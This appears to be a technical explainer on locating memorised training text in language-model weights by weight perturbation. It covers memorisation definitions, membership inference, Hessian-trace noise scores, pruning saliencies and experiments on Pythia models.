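# Localising memorisation in the weights of large language models by weight perturbation

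## What memorisation is, and what it means to locate it in weights

Memorisation in a large language model is its ability to reproduce passages of its training text, sometimes word for word and at length. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example from four GPT-Neo models trained on The Pile, a public collection of about 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and computer code. Each model was prompted with a page of quotations that broke off after the words "A new idea is first". The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, continued "condemned as ridiculous, and then dismissed as trivial", finished the saying, credited it to William James and went on to the next quotation, exactly as in the training data. The 2.7-billion-parameter model produced the same eight words, then a different ending and the name of George Bernard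 Shaw. The 1.3-billion-parameter model produced a different saying, and the smallest repeated itself about being "a man of principle".

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, usually called weights, and these numbers are all the model keeps from its training documents. The largest model therefore reproduced the whole William James passage from its 6 billion parameters, without looking it up. One way to find out which weights were responsible is weight perturbation, which means deliberately changing some of the weights by adding noise, rounding, resetting or deleting them, then checking whether this disrupts the memorised passage more than other text. Locating a passage matters for privacy and copyright because a developer who knew where it was stored might be able to remove it without affecting the rest of the model.

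### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. One part of each layer is a set of parallel attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For each text, each head computes how much to draw from each earlier position. These proportions are called "attention weights", although they are not weights in the sense of trained parameters.

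The other half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a simple non-linear function transforms them, and another matrix maps the result back to the original size. Each number in the longer list is called a neuron. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

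The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage of $T$ tokens the average is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among ten tokens. A passage that it has by heart will usually have a perplexity close to 1.

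### Three definitions of memorisation

Most work on weights uses extractable memorisation. Carlini and colleagues define a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain some prefix $p$ of $k$ tokens followed by $s$, and the model produces $s$ when prompted with $p$ under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should always give the same continuation. Scoring is usually pass or fail by exact match, and Carlini and colleagues required the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, to match.

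How much counts as memorised depends heavily on $k$. On a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. Edit distance is a softer score, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the model's output from the true continuation. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) divides this number by the length of the longer string, so a similarity threshold of 0.9 allows five edits in a 50-token continuation.

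Counterfactual memorisation concerns what training on a particular text changed. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training text $x$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)],$$

where $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on a subset $S$ of the data, and $M$ is its accuracy on $x$, token by token, when it has the true preceding text in front of it. The formula subtracts the average accuracy of models trained without the text from that of models trained with it. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Nobody can do that with a large model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* offers a cheaper route borrowed from econometrics, a difference-in-differences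 design, which estimates the same effect for one particular model from its behaviour on a small set of texts over the course of training.

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given text was in the training data. An attacker computes a score for each text, such as its loss, and classifies every text beyond some threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members classified as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members classified as members. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random member scores as more member-like than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

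Researchers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, often 1%, because an attack that fails on most texts may still identify a few with high confidence. An attack can score above chance on this measure but not on AUC. *CheckMIABench* (2026) re-tested several attacks on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none reached an AUC significantly above 0.5. Yet on the smallest model, MoPe had a true-positive rate about two and a half times the chance level at a false-positive rate of 1%. This advantage shrank on larger models.

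All three definitions require knowing what the training data contained, which outsiders don't know for most models. Much of the research therefore uses Pythia, a family of models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data (The Pile) and intermediate checkpoints are public, or OLMo, a later family that is also fully open. For example, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) used Pythia and drew members from The Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, so that the two were similar in source and period.

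The definitions give conflicting results even for ordinary texts. All four GPT-Neo models continue the Apache software licence word for word, so it is extractable. Its counterfactual memorisation should be close to zero, though, because a model trained without one copy would still have learned the licence from the many others. Zhang and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation for similar texts. Two near-identical notices about share options, one for Digital Realty Trust and one for Abercrombie & Fitch, each scored about 0.04, while a press release written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Even a text with a high score may not be extractable, because a model that gets 49 of 50 tokens right has an accuracy of 98% on the passage but fails the exact match.

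Membership inference also differs from extraction. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks, which trains many reference models on different subsets of the data to learn how including a text changes the loss on it. Under ordinary training conditions the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and they found no correlation between its success on a text and whether they could extract that text. A method that finds the weights responsible for extractable text has therefore not necessarily found the weights that make membership detectable.

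### Why control text is needed

A sample of extractable passages will include some that any competent model could finish without having memorised them. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, a family of models trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was therefore memorised.

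Liu and colleagues trained a model, listed the 50-token sequences it could complete, deleted those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. In the cases they looked into, near-copies had remained in the data. When they deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence, the retrained model could still complete about 1% of the sequences, and these were increasingly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated an experiment of Liu and colleagues while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although none had occurred verbatim in its training data. A text can therefore be memorised even if it is absent from the data, so a researcher who wants an unmemorised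 comparison has to check the model's output as well as the corpus.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier argue in *Guess or Recall?* (AAAI 2026) that the model processes the easy passages differently. They sort Pythia's extractable passages into two groups. A passage is guessed if its continuation repeats or increments a template in the prefix, or overlaps with the prefix by about half; otherwise it is recalled. For example, a run of drawing commands in which only the numbers go up, with two copies in The Pile, is guessed, while a news passage about the Germanwings pilot, with 783 copies, is recalled. They then trained small image-recognition networks on maps of the model's attention weights to tell guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages apart. The F1 score (a combination of precision and completeness) was at least 89% for each class. With an older four-way scheme, which relied partly on the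 number of copies, the score was 64.7%.

Part of that success follows from how "guessed" is defined. The rule looks for overlap between prefix and continuation, and attention maps show repetition as diagonal lines whether or not the model has memorised anything. Still, Dentan and colleagues report that 54% of the passages Stoehr and colleagues used in 2024 to tie memorisation to a low-layer attention head were snippets of code. A search for memorisation in such a sample could instead find the mechanism for continuing a pattern.

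Weight-perturbation experiments need control text, which is text of the same kind and difficulty as the memorised text but which the model has not memorised. Without it, an experimenter who adds noise to a layer and finds that the model can no longer reproduce the William James quotation cannot tell whether the noise damaged a memory or made the model worse at English in general. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) shows one way to build a control set. The study dropped code and repetitive passages, divided the remaining texts into those with up to five copies in the training data and those with more, and matched each group with non-extractable texts from the same range of copies. This controls for duplication, but the control texts still started from a higher loss than the memorised ones.

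They also found a weakness in the exact-match criterion. Their passages came from a published list of sequences that Pythia models reproduce for 32 tokens after a 32-token prefix, but when they reran the models, between 10% and 20% of the passages were not reproduced exactly. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between hardware and software setups. A broken match after a weight perturbation is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter first confirms which passages the unperturbed model reproduces on the same machine. Reporting the loss also helps, because it changes gradually.

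### Four things that "located here" can mean

The claim that a model's memory of a passage sits in a certain attention head could mean several things. The head's weights could be *necessary*, so that damaging them stops the model from recalling the passage. They could be *sufficient*, so that putting them into an otherwise similar model that was never trained on the passage would make that model recite it. They could be *specific* to memorised text, so that damaging them leaves general ability and performance on control text intact. Or they could be *shared*, so that many memorised passages depend on them. An experiment that establishes one of these properties often leaves the others open.

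Necessity is the easiest to show and the least informative. The embedding matrix is necessary for recalling anything, since the model can't process a prompt without it. When Eichin and colleagues zeroed increasing numbers of the weights their method had picked out, mostly in the embeddings, recall broke down, but the loss on control text worsened along with it. The weights were therefore necessary for recall but not specific to it. They concluded that the large changes to the embeddings were a by-product of training, and left the embeddings out of their later interventions.

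Setting the weights of head 0 in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to zero left only 6 of 64 memorised passages extractable, so the head is necessary for most of them. It is not fully specific to them, because the loss on control text also rose by about 0.25, a roughly 28% increase in perplexity. The experiment does not show that the head is sufficient for recall. The head may hold none of the passages' wording and only do an early step, such as passing on information about preceding tokens, that recall relies on more than ordinary prediction does. Removing such a head would be a poor way to delete one private telephone number from a model, because it would also stop the model from reproducing dozens of unrelated passages.

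This result also seems to conflict with *Guess or Recall?*, which associates low layers with guessed passages and the last few layers with recalled ones. Eichin and colleagues found the lower layers most involved even though they had already removed code and repetitive text. However, the two studies measured different things. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan and colleagues identified the attention patterns that help a classifier recognise a recalled passage. They call this localisation indirect because they did not disable any part of the model, and a layer can carry a clear sign of recall without being necessary for it.

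Failing to find a necessary component is only weak evidence that memorisation is not localised. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, the same search found no single head whose removal eliminated recall. Eichin and colleagues suspect that larger models have a more refined and replicated version of the mechanism. If either of two heads is sufficient for recall, given the rest of the model, then neither is necessary, and deleting them one at a time will leave recall intact.

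## What a weight perturbation measures

An experimenter can zero an attention head's weights, add random noise to them or round them, then compare the change in loss on memorised text with the change on control text. The size of the change depends partly on how much the model relies on those weights to predict the text. It also depends on how far the procedure moved the weights and in which directions, which has nothing to do with memorisation. The same approximation of the loss applies to all three procedures and is simplest for noise.

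### The expected rise in loss under noise

Write $w$ for the list of a model's $N$ weights and $L(w)$ for its loss on one passage. Add to each weight an independent random number $\varepsilon_i$ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance $s^2$, so that $s$ is the typical size of a change. If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss approximately:

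$$L(w+\varepsilon) \approx L(w) + \sum_i g_i \varepsilon_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j.$$

The gradient entry $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along weight $i$, or how fast the slope along that weight changes as the weight moves. An off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ is how fast the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves.

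Now average over many draws of the noise. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the gradient term averages to zero. The product $\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j$ for two different weights also averages to zero, because their noise is independent, while $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages to $s^2$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian is left:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+\varepsilon)] - L(w) \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii} = \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

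The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. *MoPe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this average rise in loss as a membership inference score, on the hypothesis that the loss curves more sharply around a text the model was trained on. The score beat an attack based on the loss alone on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The curvature along a typical weight is tiny, but it adds up over the many weights in a language model. Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, measured an average curvature of 0.000316 per weight in a standard transformer with 124 million parameters, so the trace is about 39,000. By the formula, noise with $s = 0.005$, the value Li and colleagues used for most of their models, would raise that model's loss by about 0.5 and multiply its perplexity by 1.6.

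A single block can be scored by adding noise only to its weights. The expected rise is then $\frac{s^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H_{bb})$, where $H_{bb}$ is the part of the Hessian whose rows and columns both belong to block $b$. Every diagonal entry belongs to exactly one block, so the scores of separate blocks add up to the score of the whole model. A large matrix may score higher than an attention head just because it has more weights. Dividing by the number of weights corrects for this, if the experimenter wants to compare average curvature.

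The average leaves out the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, so it doesn't measure interactions between weights. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel. Training lowers the average loss over a dataset, so the model may not be at a minimum for any particular passage. If the negative curvatures for a passage outweigh the positive ones, the trace is negative and noise will on average improve the model's prediction of that passage.

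### Why a few draws can mislead

The formula describes an average over endless draws, and a single draw can land far from it. To second order, the variance of the rise in one draw is

$$\mathrm{Var} = s^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{s^4}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H^2),$$

where $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes and $\mathrm{Tr}(H^2)$ is the sum of the squares of all the Hessian's entries. The $s^2\lVert g \rVert^2$ comes from the gradient term, which averages to zero but is rarely zero in any one draw: each weight contributes $g_i \varepsilon_i$, with variance $g_i^2 s^2$. The rest comes from the curvature. Along the diagonal, $\varepsilon_i^2$ has variance $2s^4$, so $\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\varepsilon_i^2$ has variance $\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}^2 s^4$, and the off-diagonal products supply the remainder. There is no covariance between the two parts, since it would involve an odd number of noise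 factors, which average to zero.

Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the variance by $n$. The gradient part causes more trouble because its standard deviation is proportional to $s$, while the expected rise is proportional to $s^2$. Halving $s$ makes the Taylor approximation more accurate but doubles this error relative to the expected rise. Suppose a block has a gradient norm $\lVert g \rVert$ of 2 and a trace of 400. With $s = 0.01$, the expected rise is 0.02, and the gradient part alone has a standard deviation of 0.02 per draw. Averaging 20 draws would leave an error of about 22% of the expected rise, and reducing it to 10% would take 100 draws.

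Li and colleagues used 20 draws for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and 10 for the two larger ones. They suspect that their attack got weaker as models got larger because the variance grew, but they don't calculate it. Halving the number of draws would by itself raise the error by about 40%. Apart from that, the formula doesn't imply that larger models generally have noisier scores. If $k$ directions in weight space have the same curvature and the rest have none, the curvature part of the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/k}$ times the mean, so a larger model with a higher $k$ would have a more precise score. Whether larger models are noisier depends on their gradients and on how concentrated their curvature is.

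Drawing perturbations in pairs of opposite sign removes the gradient's contribution to the variance. The experimenter averages the loss at $w+\varepsilon$ and $w-\varepsilon$. The gradient term has opposite signs at the two points and cancels, while the curvature term is the same at both, so each pair's average has a variance of $\frac{s^4}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H^2)$. A pair takes two evaluations, the same number as two independent draws, whose average has a variance of $\frac{1}{2}s^2\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{4}s^4\,\mathrm{Tr}(H^2)$. Pairing therefore gives a lower variance when $\lVert g \rVert^2$ exceeds $\frac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H^2)$. At zero gradient, it doubles the variance for the same amount of computing. Since a model is rarely at a minimum for an individual passage, pairs will often be the better choice.

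The method has been tested mainly in training. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, fine-tuned image classifiers while adding noise to the weights at every step, aiming for solutions with a smaller trace. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, test accuracy was 59.8% with ordinary training, 60.4% with one-sided Gaussian noise and 62.3% with paired noise. Their algorithm can also average several pairs at each step, so pairing may not account for all the improvement.

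Zhang, Li and Ju also checked the trace formula. In their fine-tuned networks, the average rise in loss over 100 draws agreed with $\frac{s^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ to within 3%. Li and colleagues found weaker agreement in a network for recognising handwritten digits, which was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation between their noise score and the exact trace, point by point, was only 0.42. The results likely differ in part because Zhang, Li and Ju measured the loss over the whole training set. After training, the gradient of that loss should be close to zero, but the gradients of individual examples need not be. Localisation studies usually face the harder case because they need the score for particular passages.

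There are two other ways to save computation. The first is to apply the same noise to the memorised and the control text, which removes the error they have in common, because the variance of the difference depends only on how far their gradients and Hessians differ. The second is to estimate the trace without moving the weights. The Hessian of a 124-million-parameter model has about 15 quadrillion entries, too many to store, but software can compute its product with a vector $v$ by differentiating twice. If the entries of $v$ are random signs, $v^\top H v$ averages to $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, and the gradient does not contribute to the estimate. Gai and colleagues averaged over ten such vectors.

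### Scores for deletion and their relation to noise

Deleting a weight moves it from $w_i$ to zero, so the change is $\varepsilon_i = -w_i$. Putting this into the same expansion gives the approximate cost of deleting a whole block:

$$\Delta L_{\text{delete}} \approx -\sum_{i \in b} g_i w_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in b}\sum_{j \in b} H_{ij}\, w_i w_j.$$

Several of the scores that researchers use to rank weights are pieces of this formula.

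The simplest related measure is the size of the gradient, $\sqrt{\sum_{i \in b} g_i^2}$, which is the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance for a very small step. It omits both curvature and the size of the weights, so a block at a sharp minimum scores zero, the same as a block where the loss is flat. By contrast, averaging over noise cancels the gradient and keeps the curvature.

Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives the score in Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, a method for pruning a network before training. They attach a switch to each weight, equal to 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is deleted, and calculate how fast the loss changes as the switch begins to move away from 1. That rate is $g_i w_i$, and the score is its absolute value as a share of the total:

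$$\frac{\lvert g_i w_i \rvert}{\sum_k \lvert g_k w_k \rvert}.$$

The measure omits curvature, and taking the absolute value removes the sign, which shows whether deleting a weight would raise or lower the loss. Lee and colleagues wanted to keep any weight with a large influence, good or bad, so that training could use it. The sign matters in a search for memorisation, because a weight whose deletion improves recall of a passage is very unlikely to be where the passage is stored.

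Optimal Brain Damage, an early pruning method, uses curvature instead. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, define the saliency of a weight as

$$\frac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2.$$

This result follows from the full expansion under three assumptions. The first is that training has converged, which removes the gradient term. The second is that the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian can be ignored, so the change in loss from deleting several weights is the sum of the changes from deleting each one separately. The third is that the loss is close to quadratic, so higher-order terms are not needed even though deletion may change a weight by a large amount.

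On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, Le Cun and colleagues found that the predicted loss matched the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30%. They attributed the divergence beyond that point to the Hessian's off-diagonal entries and, for larger weights, to the higher-order terms. The assumption about convergence is also doubtful for a search on a single passage, because the gradient on that passage may not be zero even in a fully trained model.

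The off-diagonal entries matter most when weights contribute to the same behaviour. Take two weights of size 1, each with curvature 2, and let the off-diagonal entry between them also be 2. Deleting either one raises the loss by 1, but deleting both raises it by 4. Optimal Brain Damage, which assumes a diagonal Hessian, would predict 2. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* describes a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, which drops this assumption and calculates how the remaining weights should change to compensate for the deletion. This adjustment is useful for compression, but it would make a localisation experiment harder to interpret, because the adjusted model might reproduce the passage using other weights.

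Wanda, a later pruning method designed for large language models, replaces the training loss with a much simpler objective. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a matrix as

$$\lvert W_{ij} \rvert \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over a set of sample tokens. A small weight on a very large input can therefore outrank a large weight on a small one. Sun and colleagues describe their method as similar to Optimal Brain Damage applied to each output separately, with the aim of preserving that output. The score omits what the rest of the model does with the output. If the sample tokens come from a memorised passage, Wanda will find weights that carry strong signals while the model processes it, but the model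 may not need those signals to produce the next word.

The top Hessian eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction,

$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} v^\top H v.$$

A researcher can estimate the Hessian's eigenvalue with the largest absolute value by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian and rescaling the result to length 1, which turns the vector towards the dominant direction. Unlike the trace, this eigenvalue depends on the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. It does not measure curvature in other directions, the gradient or the size of the weights.

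### Two blocks that noise cannot tell apart

A small example shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose the gradient is zero, the Hessian is diagonal, and $s = 0.1$. Block A has four weights with values 0.1, 1, 1 and 1 and curvatures 8, 0, 0 and 0. Block B has four weights, each with value 1 and curvature 2.

Both traces are 8, so noise raises the expected loss by $\frac{0.01}{2} \times 8 = 0.04$ in either block. Deleting A raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$, because its three large weights lie in flat directions and setting them to zero doesn't change the loss. Deleting B raises the loss by $4 \times \frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 4$, a hundred times as much.

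| Score for the block | Formula | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rise under noise | $\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gradient size | $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Weight times gradient, before taking shares | $\sum_i \lvert g_i w_i \rvert$ | 0 | 0 |
| Half the curvature times the squared weight | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii} w_i^2$ | 0.04 | 4 |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\max}$ | 8 | 2 |

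The table omits Wanda's score because it depends on the inputs, which the example doesn't specify. The noise score is the same for both blocks, the eigenvalue is much larger for A, the deletion score is much larger for B, and the two gradient scores are zero for both.

These results are all correct, because noise and pruning test different things. Noise moves every weight by about 0.1 regardless of its size, while pruning moves each weight by its full value. In block B, pruning moves the weights ten times as far as noise does, and the damage grows with the square of the distance. Noise therefore measures how precisely the weights must keep their present values, while pruning measures what the model loses without them. Pruning a block can do little damage even when its weights must be precise, so a selective effect of noise may not appear when the same block is pruned.

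The expansion also applies to the other procedures. Rounding weights to a grid with spacing $d$ moves each of them by at most $d/2$. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, their variance is $d^2/12$ and the expected rise in loss is $\frac{d^2}{24}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, so fine rounding measures much the same thing as noise. Resetting weights to an earlier checkpoint moves them in a specific direction, undoing the change training has made since then. The gradient term therefore does not average out, and neither the trace nor the size of the weights is enough to predict the result.

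### The scale of the weights

Another problem with comparing noise scores between blocks is that different weights can define the same model. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a network with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing all those in the next layer by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, because the two changes cancel.

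The noise scores do change. A weight that is ten times as large has to change by ten times as much to have the same effect, so the slope along it falls by a factor of 10 and the curvature by a factor of 100. If both layers originally scored 0.04, the enlarged layer scores 0.0004 and the shrunken layer scores 4. An experimenter could therefore make either layer look like the place where a passage is stored without changing the model's outputs.

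The same rescaling works in transformers, even without ReLU. An attention head's value matrix extracts the information to be passed on, and its output matrix writes that information into the vector at the current position. The only operation between them is a weighted average over positions, so multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

Dividing the trace by the number of weights, as Gai and colleagues do, corrects for the size of a block but not for this. One remedy is to make the noise proportional to each weight, with $\varepsilon_i = s\,\lvert w_i \rvert\,\delta_i$ and $\delta_i$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The expected rise becomes

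$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii} w_i^2 = \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\lvert w \rvert)\, H\, \mathrm{diag}(\lvert w \rvert)\big).$$

In the matrix on the right, every entry $H_{ij}$ is multiplied by $\lvert w_i \rvert \lvert w_j \rvert$. Cheng and colleagues call this matrix the adaptive Hessian. When a weight grows by a factor of 10, its square grows by a factor of 100 and its curvature shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

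That product is also twice the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage. Noise proportional to weight size therefore gives each block a score of $s^2$ times its total saliency, which ranks blocks in the same order as that method's estimate of how much deleting them would raise the loss. In the example above, with $s = 0.1$, block A scores 0.0004 and block B 0.04. Correcting for scale has changed what the noise measures, because a weight close to zero now receives almost no noise, however sharply the loss curves along it.

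Lee and colleagues criticise pruning scores based on magnitude or the Hessian for depending on the scale of the weights. This is true of magnitude, but the Hessian-based score of half the curvature times the squared weight stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. So does weight times gradient. Gradient size and the top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian can change under such a rescaling.

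A different normalisation gives each matrix noise in proportion to its overall size. Gai and colleagues did this for one of their measurements by drawing a random direction and rescaling it, matrix by matrix, to the same length as the weights. This corrects for the rescaling of whole layers, but not for enlarging the weights into a single neuron and shrinking the weights out of it, because the noise in that neuron then no longer scales with its weights. Noise proportional to each weight corrects for that change too, but not for every change that preserves the function. For example, inserting a rotation after an attention head's value matrix and undoing it in the output matrix mixes the weights together instead of rescaling them.

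Comparing scores within one block is safer. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies its noise scores on memorised and control text by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The difference between the two scores changes, which can change a ranking of layers by that difference.

### Small noise and large noise

The trace formula is exact only in the limit as $s$ approaches zero, but experiments use nonzero noise. Li and colleagues needed noise small enough for the Taylor expansion to hold but large enough to produce a measurable difference in loss. For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they tried four noise sizes between 0.001 and 0.05 and kept the one that gave the best attack. This is a reasonable way to build an attack, but it does not guarantee that the result approximates the trace.

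A score from large noise can even be more informative than the trace. Cheng and colleagues compared the two as ways to explain the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss, in image classifiers. Among pairs of trained networks where one had both lower sharpness and smaller weights overall, they counted how often that network had the larger gap. For a ResNet18 without normalisation layers, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the adaptive Hessian trace, and in 3.4% when they used actual noise half the size of each weight. The two measures become equivalent as the noise shrinks, but at this size they ranked the networks very differently. Large noise did not do better in every case, and the study concerned generalisation rather than memorisation.

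The difference should matter for memorised text. Suppose that the correct next token has only one serious rival, and that the model scores it higher by a margin of $z = 10$. The probability of the correct token is then $p = 0.99995$, and the loss, $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, is nearly zero. The curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.000045. If noise in the weights shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5, the second-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.0006. The true average is about 0.06, roughly a hundred times as much. In about one draw in 44, the margin falls below zero and the model prefers the wrong token, which cannot be seen from the shape of the loss at $z = 10$.

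A memorised passage can therefore have a trace close to zero even though moderate noise stops the model from reproducing it. A control text with uncertain predictions has more curvature ($p(1-p)$ is 0.21 at a probability of 0.3), so very small noise could affect it more than the memorised passage, while larger noise affects the memorised passage more. This also counts against the hypothesis behind MoPe, at least for passages the model predicts with near certainty.

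Measuring both texts at several noise levels would show such a reversal. It would also test the formula, because doubling $s$ should quadruple the average rise in loss as long as curvature accounts for the result.

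## Experiments that add noise to weights or round them

### MoPe as a membership test

Li and colleagues, who introduced MoPe in 2023, ran an early test of weight noise on language models. They used eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a version of The Pile without near-duplicates. They made 10 or 20 noisy copies of each model, mostly with $s = 0.005$, and measured how much the noise raised the loss on 1,000 texts from the training set and 1,000 from the test set. They compared MoPe with an attack that uses only the original model's loss.

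| Parameters | AUC, loss alone | AUC, MoPe |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.507 | 0.612 |
| 160 million | 0.512 | 0.646 |
| 410 million | 0.513 | 0.650 |
| 1 billion | 0.516 | 0.567 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.517 | 0.571 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.504 | 0.565 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.516 |

With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013. MoPe's lead on the small models is much too large to be sampling error, but on the two largest models both attacks are within two standard errors of 0.5, the AUC for random guessing. The AUC of 0.650 for the model with 410 million parameters is also less certain, because the highest value for that model is 0.596 in an appendix that lists the AUC at each noise level. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

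The AUC depended on the noise level. At $s = 0.05$, where the trace formula predicts a rise in loss 100 times as large as at $s = 0.005$, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models tested. Noise that strong had probably damaged the models so badly that they treated training and test texts alike.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline in AUC with model size to growing error in their estimate of the trace. They could have checked this by using more draws on a large model. The smaller number of draws for the two largest models can't be the whole explanation, because AUC falls most sharply between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and both of those models had 20 draws. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, so the MoPe score and extractable memorisation move in opposite directions as models grow.

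The noise score seems to add some information to the loss. On the 12-billion-parameter model, a weighted sum of the two scores had an AUC of 0.544, higher than either alone, although Li and colleagues picked the weighting that gave the best AUC. The loss was the better attack on the small digit-recognition network, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.635 for MoPe, their noise score. MoPe's correlation with the true trace on that network was only 0.42.

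Later work has been less favourable to membership inference on Pythia. MoPe's AUC was no better than chance in the *CheckMIABench* re-test. Much of the apparent success of other attacks came from using non-members that differed from the training data in topic or style. In a result from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, cited by Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, the AUC on a 12-billion-parameter model fell from 0.796 to 0.579 once the non-members came from the same distribution as the members. Li and colleagues took both groups from The Pile, so such differences are unlikely to explain their results.

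MoPe adds noise to every weight at once and produces one number per text. That number may indicate that the model trained on the text, but even a perfect MoPe would not show which weights the text affected.

### Noise in the activations

Chen, Han and Miyao (March 2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, come closer to a claim about location, but they added noise to activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a text. They left all weights, including the embedding matrix, unchanged. They tested 20 models from six families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, and counted a passage as memorised if the model continued 32 tokens of context with the correct next 32. They then added Gaussian noise to the vectors that leave the first layer, with a standard deviation between 10% and 50% of the vectors' typical size.

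Chen and colleagues compared the noisy and clean runs layer by layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The noise lowered the similarity in the early layers. Later layers partly restored it, but less for memorised passages than for unmemorised ones.

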